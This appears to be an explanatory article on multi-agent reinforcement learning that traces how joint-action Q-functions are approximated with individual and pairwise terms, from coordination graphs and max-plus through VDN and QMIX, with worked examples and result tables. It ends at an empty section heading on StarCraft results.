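# Approximating a multi-agent Q-function with individual and pairwise terms

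## Why the value of a joint action is hard to learn

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error how to act in the same environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, drones or units in a computer game. To choose well, a team needs to estimate the value of a joint action, which combines the actions all the agents take at the same moment. The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. One widely used remedy estimates the value as a sum of terms for each agent's action and each pair of agents' actions, leaving out every effect that depends on three or more agents together. The idea goes back to work from 2001 on coordination graphs, which link agents whose actions affect one another, and researchers were still extending it in 2026.

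### Q-learning with one agent

In the single-agent setting, the agent observes the state s of its environment at each time step and picks an action a. It then receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′, partly by chance. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, but later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now has the weight γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

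The Q-function gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted future reward of taking that action in that state and then following a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). If that policy is the best one, the agent can act optimally without planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience, without a model of how the environment works. After each step the agent corrects one entry in a table:

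Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets what fraction of this difference the agent adds to the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next action has a value of 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The better-informed estimate is then 1 + 9 = 10, and the entry rises from 5 to 5.5.

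Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning's table of values converges to the values of the best policy with probability 1. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that a look-up table holds the values. With other representations, Q-learning may not converge correctly.

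A table is impractical for large problems, so a neural network replaces it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard version, the deep Q-network. The network, with weights θ, takes the state as input and outputs one value for each action. Training adjusts θ to reduce the squared error (y − Q_θ(s, a))², where y = r + γ max over a′ of Q_θ⁻(s′, a′). Here θ⁻ denotes the weights of an older copy of the network, which is updated only occasionally so that the target does not shift at every step. Training on random samples from a buffer of past steps adds further stability. Because the network outputs the values of all actions together, a single pass is enough to find the maximum.

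### From one action to a joint action

Now let n agents act at once and receive one shared reward. A joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) consists of one action for each agent, all taken at the same time step, and the joint Q-function Q(s, **a**) is the expected discounted future reward of that joint action in state s. As Amato shows, the update carries over with joint actions in place of single ones:

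Q(s, **a**) ← Q(s, **a**) + α [ r + γ max over **a**′ of Q(s′, **a**′) − Q(s, **a**) ]

(In many tasks no agent sees the full state. The agents' histories of observations and actions then stand in for s, and the form of the update stays the same.)

The maximum is hard to compute because it now runs over every joint action. If each of n agents has m actions, there are mⁿ joint actions. Eight agents with six actions each already have more than a million (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020, *Deep Coordination Graphs*), and ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 (Bista, 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Every learning step and every later decision by the team requires this search.

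Learning the entries is no easier than searching them. At one joint action per second, a team of ten would need 113 days to try each joint action once in a single state, and the convergence proof assumes that every joint action is tried infinitely often in every state. A neural network can generalise from the joint actions it has seen to those it has not, but the number of joint actions it must cover grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021) adds that a deep Q-network usually needs an output node for each joint action, so the computation and samples required both scale poorly.

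The difficulty also arises outside robotics and games. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), the agents are language models, and the joint action space grows in the same way. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) covers single agents whose actions have many components. For these agents too, the computation needed to find an exact maximum grows exponentially with the number of components, unless the value function has a structure that allows each component to be maximized over separately.

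### The order of an interaction

How well a sum of small terms can replace the full table depends on how the agents' actions combine. This is easiest to see in games that end after one joint action, where the Q-value is the expected reward. In the table below, agent 1 adds 2 to the reward by choosing "1", and agent 2 adds 3 by doing the same.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
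| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 3 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 2 | 5 |

Two individual terms reproduce this table exactly. An individual term, which many papers call a utility, is a part of the approximate value that depends on only one agent's action. Two such terms can reproduce a two-by-two table if and only if its diagonals have the same sum, and here 0 + 5 = 3 + 2.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses a game that fails the test. The team earns 10 if the two agents' actions match and nothing otherwise.

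| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 0 | 10 |

The diagonals sum to 20 and 0, so no pair of individual terms fits. If each agent keeps Q-values for its own actions only and both explore at random, each agent's two values settle at 5, and neither action looks better. The table requires a pairwise term, which depends on the actions of two agents (many papers call it a payoff). Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a stronger result for the mirror-image game, in which the team earns 1 if the actions differ. Their proof also rules out more elaborate ways of combining individual terms, as long as each agent is supposed to find its part of any best joint action by maximising its own term.

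Individual and pairwise terms together cannot always represent the value of a joint action either. For example, they cannot do so when three agents each choose 0 or 1 and the team earns a reward of 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward if agent 3 chooses 0 | Reward if agent 3 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
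| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who knows two of the actions still knows nothing about the reward, because the remaining agent can turn it either way. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, prove that no sum of individual and pairwise terms gives such a table. Take the eight rewards, put a plus sign before those with an even number of 1s and a minus sign before the others, and add them up. A term that ignores at least one agent contributes zero to this total, since a change in the ignored agent's action flips the sign and leaves the term as it was. Individual terms and pairwise terms all ignore someone when there are three agents, so any sum of them must give zero. The table gives −4. (Gupta and colleagues reward even numbers instead and print a total of −2. The correct figure for their version is +4, and the proof goes through.)

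The order of an interaction is the number of agents whose actions must be known together to compute an effect on value. The three tables contain effects of order one, two and three, and any interaction of order three or more is called higher-order. The order can be one even in a team of a hundred, if each agent adds its own amount to the reward. The joint Q-function can also have a higher order than the reward. If a door opens only when three agents push at once, and the reward lies behind it, the immediate reward for pushing may be zero for everyone. The value of pushing still depends on what all three agents do.

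When actions are binary, a table of joint-action values can be split exactly into individual, pairwise and higher-order parts. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) contains the theorem that every function of binary inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of parity functions, one for each subset of the inputs, and that these parity functions are orthogonal. The odd-number reward is ½ plus a multiple of the parity of all three actions, so it has no individual or pairwise part. Because of the orthogonality, the best fit that individual and pairwise terms can reach, by squared error over the eight joint actions, is the constant ½. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the size of the subset its degree, and calls dropping all terms from a chosen degree upwards a low-degree truncation. The part of a joint Q-function lost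 in this way is the truncation error.

Parity is the worst case, a table made entirely of what the truncation removes. The reason to accept the risk is the saving in numbers. Among n agents there are n!/(d!(n−d)!) groups of d agents, and a group's table has mᵈ entries. For ten agents with five actions each, in a single state, that gives:

| Terms | Groups | Entries per group | Entries in all |
|---|---|---|---|
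| Individual | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Pairwise | 45 | 25 | 1,125 |
| Three-way | 120 | 125 | 15,000 |
| Full joint table | 1 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The individual and pairwise terms have 1,175 entries in total, about one for every 8,300 in the full table. Each entry also gets data more often. When all agents act at random, a given entry in a pair's table comes up once every 25 steps on average, compared with once in nearly ten million steps for a given joint action.

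Finding the greedy joint action, the one with the highest approximate Q-value, can be hard even when the Q-function has few terms. If all the terms are individual, each agent can choose its own best action separately. With pairwise terms, an agent's best action can depend on what other agents choose. Gupta and colleagues note that exact maximisation is then NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

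### Accurate values and right choices

An approximation can get the values wrong or lead to the wrong choice. Castellini and colleagues measure the mean squared error over all joint actions and how well the approximation preserves their ranking. Two approximations can have the same error even though only one picks the best joint action, as two small games show. In the first, two agents earn 10 if both lift a gate and nothing otherwise. In the second, a plant has two broken pumps and needs only one. A running plant is worth 10, each repair costs 4, and each agent decides whether to repair its own pump. The fitted columns give the sum of individual terms with the lowest squared error.

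| Who acts | Gate: true | Gate: fitted | Pumps: true | Pumps: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Agent 1 only | 0 | 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Agent 2 only | 0 | 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Both | 10 | 7.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

Every fitted value in both games is off by 2.5. In the gate game, this error does no harm, since both agents lift and the team earns 10. In the plant game, however, both agents repair and the team earns 2 when it could have earned 6. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reaches the same result for a general two-component repair game, where sums of individual terms work for systems that need every component but miss the best joint action when one component can back up the other.

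If every approximate value lies within ε of the true one, the greedy joint action is worth at most 2ε less than the best, because the approximation can overestimate the chosen action by up to ε and underestimate the best one by up to ε. In the plant example, the loss is 4 and the bound is 5. But the bound is often loose. In a small version of a game that Castellini and colleagues study, three agents earn 1 if exactly one of them sends a message. This reward includes a three-way interaction, so the best fit with individual and pairwise terms is off by 3/8 for every joint action. But that fit gives 5/8 to each joint action with one sender and at most 3/8 to all the others, so the greedy choice is right.

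Agents can also learn to coordinate despite a poor representation. In the matching game of Claus and Boutilier, agents that ignored each other learned to coordinate once they began to favour whichever action looked better. Chance differences led them to one of the two matching pairs, each in about half of the trials, and agents that learned values for all four joint actions did only somewhat better. In longer tasks, however, accurate values matter even to a team that cares only about its choices, because the Q-learning target includes the approximate value of the next greedy joint action, and an error in that value passes into the estimates for earlier states.

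Agents can choose badly matched actions even when they know the exact value of every joint action. Amato gives the example of two equally good joint actions. Agents who choose separately may each pick their part of a different one, so they need some way to agree. Methods that approximate the joint Q-function differ in whether agents can communicate at run time to reach agreement, whether they have shared or individual rewards, and whether they learn by Q-learning or by fitting known rewards directly. These differences, rather than the number of agents in each term, could explain a gap between two published results.

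## 2001 to 2006: sums over linked agents, stored in tables

The first methods that represented a joint Q-function as a sum of small terms let the agents communicate before every action and relied on a designer who knew which agents affect one another. These methods built on the coordination graph, which Guestrin, Koller and Parr described in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* in 2001. The graph has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents whose actions appear together in some term. A term could cover more than two agents, although the paper's worked example has only pairs.

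### Where the terms come from

The 2001 method plans with a known model of the environment, so it involves no trial and error. The state consists of many variables, and the next value of each variable depends on only a few variables and a few agents' actions. Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value of a state by a weighted sum of functions hⱼ, each of which depends on a few variables. Looking one step ahead then gives

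Q(s, **a**) = Σ rⱼ(s, **a**) + γ Σ wⱼ E[hⱼ(s′)]

where the rⱼ are local rewards, the wⱼ are weights and E stands for the expected value over next states. The expected value of hⱼ depends only on the actions that can change its variables, so every part of the sum involves few agents.

The test problem was a computer network in which each agent looks after one machine and decides whether to reboot it. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. With 30 machines there are more than 10²⁸ states and a billion joint actions. When each hⱼ depended on one machine, the Q-function had only individual terms and the agents could act without communicating. This version outperformed two earlier methods in which neighbours share rewards or values. Adding functions of two neighbouring machines produced pairwise terms, which raised the estimated value further on a star-shaped network. On a network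 of interlinked rings, however, the version with pairwise terms required too much computation to run.

Guestrin and colleagues find the weights by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Written out in full, the program has one constraint for every combination of state and joint action. They reduce the number of constraints with variable elimination, the same procedure the agents use to choose their actions.

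### Removing one agent at a time

Suppose four agents form a ring with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 1–4, and each chooses 0 or 1. The table below gives a pairwise term for each edge. The first column lists the two agents' actions, with the lower-numbered agent's action first.

| Actions | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | f₃₄ | f₁₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
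| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Only f₃₄ and f₁₄ depend on agent 4's action, so agent 4 can work out its best reply to each combination of a₁ and a₃ without considering agent 2.

| a₁ | a₃ | f₃₄ + f₁₄ if a₄ = 0 | f₃₄ + f₁₄ if a₄ = 1 | Best reply | Value e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The last column is a new term e₄(a₁, a₃), which replaces f₃₄ and f₁₄ and links agents 1 and 3, which had no edge before. Agent 3 then maximises f₂₃(a₂, a₃) + e₄(a₁, a₃) over its own action. The result, e₃(a₁, a₂), is 7 for (0, 0), 6 for (0, 1), 11 for (1, 0) and 7 for (1, 1). Adding f₁₂ gives totals of 11, 6, 12 and 10, so agents 1 and 2 choose 1 and 0. Working in reverse order, agent 3 and then agent 4 choose their best replies, which are both 1. The greedy joint action is (1, 0, 1, 1), with a value of 12. The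 edge between agents 1 and 2 contributes only 1 of a possible 4, but their choices let the other three edges contribute 11.

The amount of computation depends on how many neighbours each agent has when it is removed. If an agent has w neighbours and every agent has m actions, the new term has mʷ entries, and filling it in takes mʷ⁺¹ sums. The largest w is the induced width of the graph for that order of removal. It is 1 for a line of agents removed from one end, and 2 for a ring. In a ring of 30 agents with two actions each, elimination needs about 230 sums, while there are more than a billion joint actions.

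The order in which agents are removed affects the amount of computation but not the value of the answer. In a star-shaped graph, removing the central agent first creates a table over the actions of all the outer agents, while removing the outer agents first creates only tables over one agent's actions. Finding the best order is NP-complete. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, use a rule of thumb and remove the agent with the fewest neighbours.

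When every pair of agents has an edge, no order of removing agents helps. With ten agents and five actions each, the 45 pairwise terms have only 1,125 entries in a given state, but removing the first agent creates a table of 5⁹ entries, almost two million. Filling it in takes 5¹⁰ sums, one for every joint action.

### Pairwise terms and maximum cut

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty for all graphs, because maximising a sum of pairwise terms includes the maximum cut problem as a special case, which has been known to be NP-hard since the 1970s. The maximum cut problem is to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

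A maximum cut problem can be written as a choice of joint action. Each node is an agent whose actions, 0 and 1, stand for the two groups. Each edge has a pairwise term that is 1 if its two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. The value of a joint action is then the number of edges between the groups, so the greedy joint action is a maximum cut. A fast method for maximising any sum of pairwise terms would therefore solve maximum cut quickly.

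This construction uses two actions per agent, no individual terms and the same pairwise term on every edge. Limiting each term to at most two agents therefore does not make the problem easy, even with small action sets and identical terms.

### Max-plus message passing

When variable elimination is too slow, agents can settle for an approximate answer. Kok and Vlassis use max-plus, an adaptation of an algorithm for finding the most probable values of linked random variables. Each agent i repeatedly sends each neighbour j a message that contains one number for every action of j:

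μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ fᵢ(aᵢ) + fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ μₖᵢ(aᵢ) ] + cᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is agent i's individual term, and the sum covers the messages i has received from its neighbours k other than j. The constant cᵢⱼ keeps the numbers from growing without limit. Agent i adds fᵢ to all its incoming messages and takes the action with the highest total. Each message requires m² sums, so one round of 90 messages among ten fully linked agents with five actions each takes 2,250 sums, compared with nearly ten million for elimination.

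Max-plus is exact on a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles. Removing the edge between i and j cuts a tree into two parts. For each action of j, the message from i to j converges to the highest total that i's part and the edge can contribute. The outermost agents have only one neighbour, so their first messages are correct. The messages that depend on them are correct one round later, and so on across the tree. Since only one path connects any two agents, no term enters a total twice. Agent i's total for an action is therefore the value of the best joint action that includes it. Each agent can find its own part of the best joint action separately, unless several joint actions tie, in which case the agents have to announce their choices in turn.

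On a graph with cycles, an agent's message eventually returns to it as part of the messages it receives, so the same term may count several times. For example, three agents, all linked to one another, each choose action 0 or 1. Each pair earns 2 if its actions differ, and each agent earns 1 for choosing 0. The team can earn at most 6, when two agents choose 0 and one chooses 1. If all messages start at zero, all agents send at the same time and cᵢⱼ is zero, every message in the first round is 2 for action 0 and 3 for action 1. Each agent's total is then 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for action 0 and 3 + 3 = 6 for action 1, so all three choose 1 and the team earns nothing. In the second round, the messages are 5 for both actions, so all three choose 0 and the team earns 3. The agents alternate between these two joint actions forever and never earn 6.

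Kok and Vlassis reduce this problem with an "anytime" version, which computes the value of each joint action it encounters and keeps the best so far. In the triangle, that would earn a reward of 3.

Some guarantees still hold on graphs with cycles. Weiss and Freeman, in *On the optimality of solutions of the max-product belief propagation algorithm*, analyse the same algorithm with products in place of sums. If the graph has a single cycle, the algorithm either oscillates or settles on the optimum. They prove a weaker result for arbitrary graphs: if the messages have settled and no agent has tied best actions, any better joint action must change the actions of a set of agents that includes a connected group with more than one cycle. Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky (2005), in *MAP estimation via agreement on trees*, split a graph with cycles into a weighted combination of trees, which gives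 an upper limit on the best value. A joint action that reaches this limit must be optimal, but in some problems none does.

Max-plus was much faster than elimination on dense graphs. Kok and Vlassis generated 3,000 graphs with 15 agents and gave the edges random pairwise terms. When agents had five actions and about five neighbours each, elimination took 23.8 seconds on average and 100 rounds of max-plus took 10 milliseconds. With ten actions, elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 densest graphs. Elimination was faster only when agents had fewer than about 2.5 neighbours on average. The anytime version of max-plus found near-optimal joint actions in all the test sets, while the plain version often alternated between good and bad ones. But max-plus may do better on random terms than on those of a real task, and there was no exact answer to compare with where elimination failed.

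### Dividing the error among the terms

In 2002 Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, learned the local terms from experience, so a known model was no longer needed. Their update uses the same error as joint Q-learning, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next greedy joint action, minus the current estimate. The agents find that joint action by variable elimination on the coordination graph, and each agent corrects its own term using the full error. The terms can be tables or any other functions with a gradient, such as neural networks. Guestrin and colleagues had no test results for this version at the time, but they reported effective policies from a different method, which repeatedly fits the weights to a stored set of samples.

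Updating every term with the full error can make learning unstable. With twelve tables and a learning rate of 0.2, one update changes their sum by 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 times the error. An estimate that was 10 too low becomes 14 too high, and repeated updates increase the error. Sending the whole team's error to every agent also hides which agents earned the reward.

Kok and Vlassis (2004), in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, avoid both problems by assuming that each agent i receives its own reward Rᵢ and that the team wants to maximise the sum. Each agent has a local Q-function Qᵢ and updates it with a local error:

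δᵢ = Rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, **a***) − Qᵢ(s, **a**)

The joint action **a*** is greedy for the whole team, so Qᵢ(s′, **a***) may be lower than the best value agent i could get for itself.

In the 2006 version, every edge has its own table Qᵢⱼ, which depends on two agents' actions, and the joint Q-function is the sum of these tables. The rewards still belong to agents, however, so they have to be divided among edges. Kok and Vlassis tried two ways of doing this. Write dᵢ for the number of neighbours of agent i. The edge-based update gives each edge an equal share of its two agents' rewards:

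Qᵢⱼ ← Qᵢⱼ + α [ Rᵢ/dᵢ + Rⱼ/dⱼ + γ Qᵢⱼ(s′, a*ᵢ, a*ⱼ) − Qᵢⱼ ]

The agent-based update first computes an error for each agent and then divides that error among its edges. It sets Qᵢ to half the sum of the tables on agent i's edges, calculates δᵢ as before, and applies

Qᵢⱼ ← Qᵢⱼ + α [ δᵢ/dᵢ + δⱼ/dⱼ ]

Suppose agent 1 has edges to agents 2 and 3, which have no other neighbours. Agent 1 receives a reward of 6, the others receive nothing, and the task ends. The current estimates are Q₁₂ = 4 and Q₁₃ = 0, so their sum is 2 too low. In the edge-based update, both edges have a target of 3, so the errors are −1 for Q₁₂ and 3 for Q₁₃. In the agent-based update, the estimates for agents 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 2 and 0, so their errors are 4, −2 and 0. Each edge receives half of agent 1's error, which is 2, and the edge to agent 2 also receives that agent's error of −2. The edge errors are therefore 0 for Q₁₂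 and 2 for Q₁₃.

Both sets of errors add up to 2, but the edge-based update does not account for the neighbouring edges' predictions. In a one-step task, it moves each entry towards the average reward share for its pair of actions, even if a different edge produced the reward. The agent-based update corrects an edge only to the extent that its agents' combined estimates are wrong.

### What the tests showed

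In the 2004 test, two predators chased one prey on a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite sides join up. To catch the prey, both predators had to be next to it and exactly one had to move onto its cell. The predators' Q-values depended on their joint action only if they were within two cells of each other or both were within two cells of the prey. The idea of linking agents only in certain states came from *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin et al., 2002).

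| Method | Average steps to capture | Stored Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 16.86 | 97,020 |
| Hand-written policy | 14.43 | none |
| Sparse cooperative Q-learning | 13.14 | 32,190 |
| Full joint table | 12.87 | 242,550 |

In a test with two predators, sparse cooperative Q-learning came within about 2% of the full joint table's performance while storing less than a seventh as many values. Part of the reduction came from leaving out the other predator's position when the two were far apart. A pairwise term can express any joint effect between two agents, so this experiment could not measure how much dropping higher-order interactions hurts performance.

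The 2006 experiments had more agents. In the first, twelve agents with four actions each had to find the best of about 17 million joint actions in a single state. Each edge had one pair of actions that usually gave the highest reward, but if only one of the two agents chose its action from that pair, it received no reward from that edge. The next table gives the reward after 15,000 learning steps as a share of the optimum. Agents using edge tables chose their actions with anytime max-plus.

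| Method | 1 to 2 neighbours on average | 4 to 5 neighbours on average |
|---|---|---|
| One table per agent, covering all its neighbours | 100% | too slow |
| Edge tables, agent-based update | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Edge tables, edge-based update | 98.6% | 92.6% |
| Best of the joint actions tried at random | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| Independent learners | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Coordinated reinforcement learning (2002) | 41.1% | too slow |

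The agent-based update had a clear advantage on dense graphs, where the edge-based update barely beat random search. But the rewards were sums of pairwise terms and the learners knew the correct graph, so the truncation error was zero by design. The high scores therefore show that the method can learn a pairwise function, but not whether pairwise terms suit other tasks. The 41% for coordinated reinforcement learning is weak evidence against that method. Kok and Vlassis report that its values diverged, as the arithmetic above predicts for twelve agents and a learning rate of 0.2. A smaller learning rate might have prevented this.

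The second experiment did contain a higher-order interaction. Eight sensors stood in two rows of four, and two targets moved in the cells between them. Each sensor could focus left, focus right or do nothing, and focusing gave it a reward of −1. A target lost energy only when at least three of the four sensors around it focused on it at once. It was captured after three such hits, and three of the sensors then received a reward of 10 each. The results below are averages over the last 100 of 10,000 training episodes and include exploratory actions. All the methods with edges used variable elimination.

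| Method | Reward per episode | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, written by hand | 38.5 | 3.8 |
| Edge tables, edge-based update | 28.9 | 8.1 |
| Edge tables, agent-based update | 25.8 | 8.4 |
| One table per agent, covering all its neighbours | 24.8 | 6.4 |
| Full joint table | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Independent learners | 6.0 | 31.1 |

The method using edge tables earned the highest reward of any learning method, even though these tables could not represent the rule that three sensors must act together. The full joint table could represent the rule exactly, but required learning values for 6,561 joint actions in each state. The learner using it soon found some joint actions that captured the targets, and kept using them even though some sensors were focusing unnecessarily. The methods with larger tables captured the targets in fewer steps. After 10,000 episodes, having fewer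 values to learn mattered more for reward than being able to represent the task exactly. With much more training the order might reverse, since the full joint table has no truncation error.

Kok and Vlassis point out that one can represent an interaction among three agents in a pairwise graph by adding an artificial agent. Each of the artificial agent's actions stands for one combination of the three agents' actions, and pairwise terms force the real agents to match it. But if each real agent has m actions, the artificial agent needs m³. Later work that uses hyperedges for such interactions faces the same growth in combinations.

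### The limits of tables and hand-drawn graphs

In both versions of sparse cooperative Q-learning, a person decided which agents were linked. Leaving out an edge removes a pairwise term that the task may need. Kok and Vlassis suspected that missing links explained the small gap to the full joint table in the predator test, since coordination at longer distances might sometimes have helped. Including every possible edge avoids this risk, but it gives the agents more values to learn, makes elimination as slow as trying every joint action, and leaves max-plus without a guarantee. The 2004 paper left learning the links automatically to future work. The method in *Model-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bargiacchi, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020) outperformed sparse cooperative Q-learning by also learning a model of the environment, but it still needed the structure of the problem in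 advance.

With tables, the agents also could not apply what they learned in one state to similar states. The sensor task had only 37 states, but in the predator task, a full table for two predators and one prey has 242,550 entries on a 10-by-10 grid and nearly four million on a 20-by-20 grid. Every linked pair in a larger team would need its own table. Kok and Vlassis set function approximation aside in 2006 because they considered it harder to generalise across similar joint actions than across similar states. The 2002 formulation already allowed neural networks as local terms, and later work used deep networks for the pairwise terms.

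## 2017 and 2018: individual terms alone

Deep networks removed the need for tables, but the first deep methods to become standard for teams also left out the pairwise terms. Each agent has a single term, which depends on its own action and its own history of observations and actions, so no one has to specify a coordination graph. The agents learn together in a simulator, where the algorithm can use every agent's observations and often the full state. At run time, each agent chooses its action alone, without exchanging messages. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

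### Independent Q-learning

In independent Q-learning, which Ming Tan described in 1993, every agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. That environment changes whenever a teammate learns, so the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) note in *QMIX* that even unlimited exploration does not restore the guarantee, although the method is often a surprisingly strong baseline.

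Agents that learn from a shared reward also receive credit for things they did not do. If a teammate out of view delivers an object, every agent is rewarded for whatever it was doing. A single learner that controls the whole team avoids this problem but can produce a "lazy agent". *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two players on a football team. The team scores less on average when the weaker player shoots than when the better one does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

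### Value-decomposition networks

The remedy of Sunehag and colleagues, the value-decomposition network (VDN), approximates the joint Q-function by a plain sum:

Q(h, **a**) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is agent i's history and h is all the histories together. Training adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference between the sum and the usual Q-learning target for the team, so no agent needs a reward of its own. The individual terms do not have to predict any particular reward either, since adding 5 to one term and subtracting 5 from another leaves the sum unchanged.

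The sum is a natural choice when the team reward is a sum of amounts that individual agents earn. Even then it may not be exact, because one agent's action now can affect what another earns later, for example by blocking a corridor.

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, with ten runs of each. VDN clearly outperformed both independent learners and a single learner that chose among all joint actions. In one game, Fetch, the team earned 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when a player brought it back. Each player's term rose shortly before that player's deliveries, although the reward was the same whichever player earned it.

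Two players with eight actions each have only 64 joint actions. The single learner could represent any interaction between the players, but it still did worse than the sum of individual terms. As in Kok and Vlassis's sensor experiment, a representation that was easier to learn beat a more expressive one. But two-player tests cannot show how the sum performs in larger teams.

### QMIX

QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function of the individual terms:

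Q(s, h, **a**) ≈ f(Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ); s), where ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The condition means that raising one agent's term never lowers the team's value. A small neural network, the mixing network, computes f, and its weights are never negative, which guarantees the condition. Other networks produce these weights from the state s, so the terms can combine differently in different states. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, the value would also have to rise with every state variable. The mixing network is needed only during training, and at run time each agent uses just its own term.

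Rashid and colleagues show the difference with a game of two steps. Agent 1 first chooses between two games. In one, every joint action earns 7. The other has these rewards:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 1 | 8 |

The best additive fit to this table gives the joint action (B, B) a value of 6.5 when all joint actions are equally frequent. VDN learned 6.51 and ranked (B, B) highest within the second game, but this value was below the 7 available in the safe game, so agent 1 chose the safe game and the team earned 7. QMIX learned 8.00 and the team earned 8. One way to represent the table exactly is to give each agent a term of 0 for A and 1 for B, and apply an increasing function f to their sum, with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 8.

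Monotonic mixing can represent some higher-order interactions. If a gate opens only when all ten agents lift, the reward has an interaction of order ten, but QMIX can represent it because the reward never falls when another agent lifts. QMIX cannot exactly represent a case where an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step. The plant with two broken pumps is such a case, because a repair is worth making only if the other agent makes none. When all joint actions are equally frequent, the best monotonic fit assigns 0 to no repairs and 4⅔ to each of the other three joint actions. This fit requires each agent's term to be higher for repairing, so both agents repair and the team earns 2 instead of 6, as with a sum.

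### Why each agent can maximise alone

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave a name to the property that VDN and QMIX share. Individual terms satisfy the individual-global-max condition for a joint Q-function if the agents' separate best choices form the best joint action:

arg max over **a** of Q(h, **a**) = (arg max over a₁ of Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, arg max over aₙ of Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

If there are ties, *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that every combination of individually best actions be among the best joint actions.

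*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives the proof for a sum line by line. Each agent's best action maximizes its own term, so replacing every action in a joint action with that agent's best one cannot lower any term of the sum. The same argument works for QMIX if the agents switch one at a time, because each switch raises one input of f or leaves it unchanged, and f never falls when an input rises.

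For ten agents with five actions each, finding the greedy joint action therefore requires comparing 50 values instead of nearly ten million, in training and at run time.

The condition relates the individual terms to a particular joint Q-function. VDN and QMIX satisfy it for their own approximations, which may rank joint actions differently from the true values. If every agent sees the full state and there is a single best joint action, there are always individual terms that satisfy the condition for the true values, because each agent can assign 1 to its own part of that joint action and 0 to its other actions. As Böhmer and colleagues point out, individual terms can represent any deterministic joint policy, including an optimal one, but agents may be unable to learn it.

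### The StarCraft results

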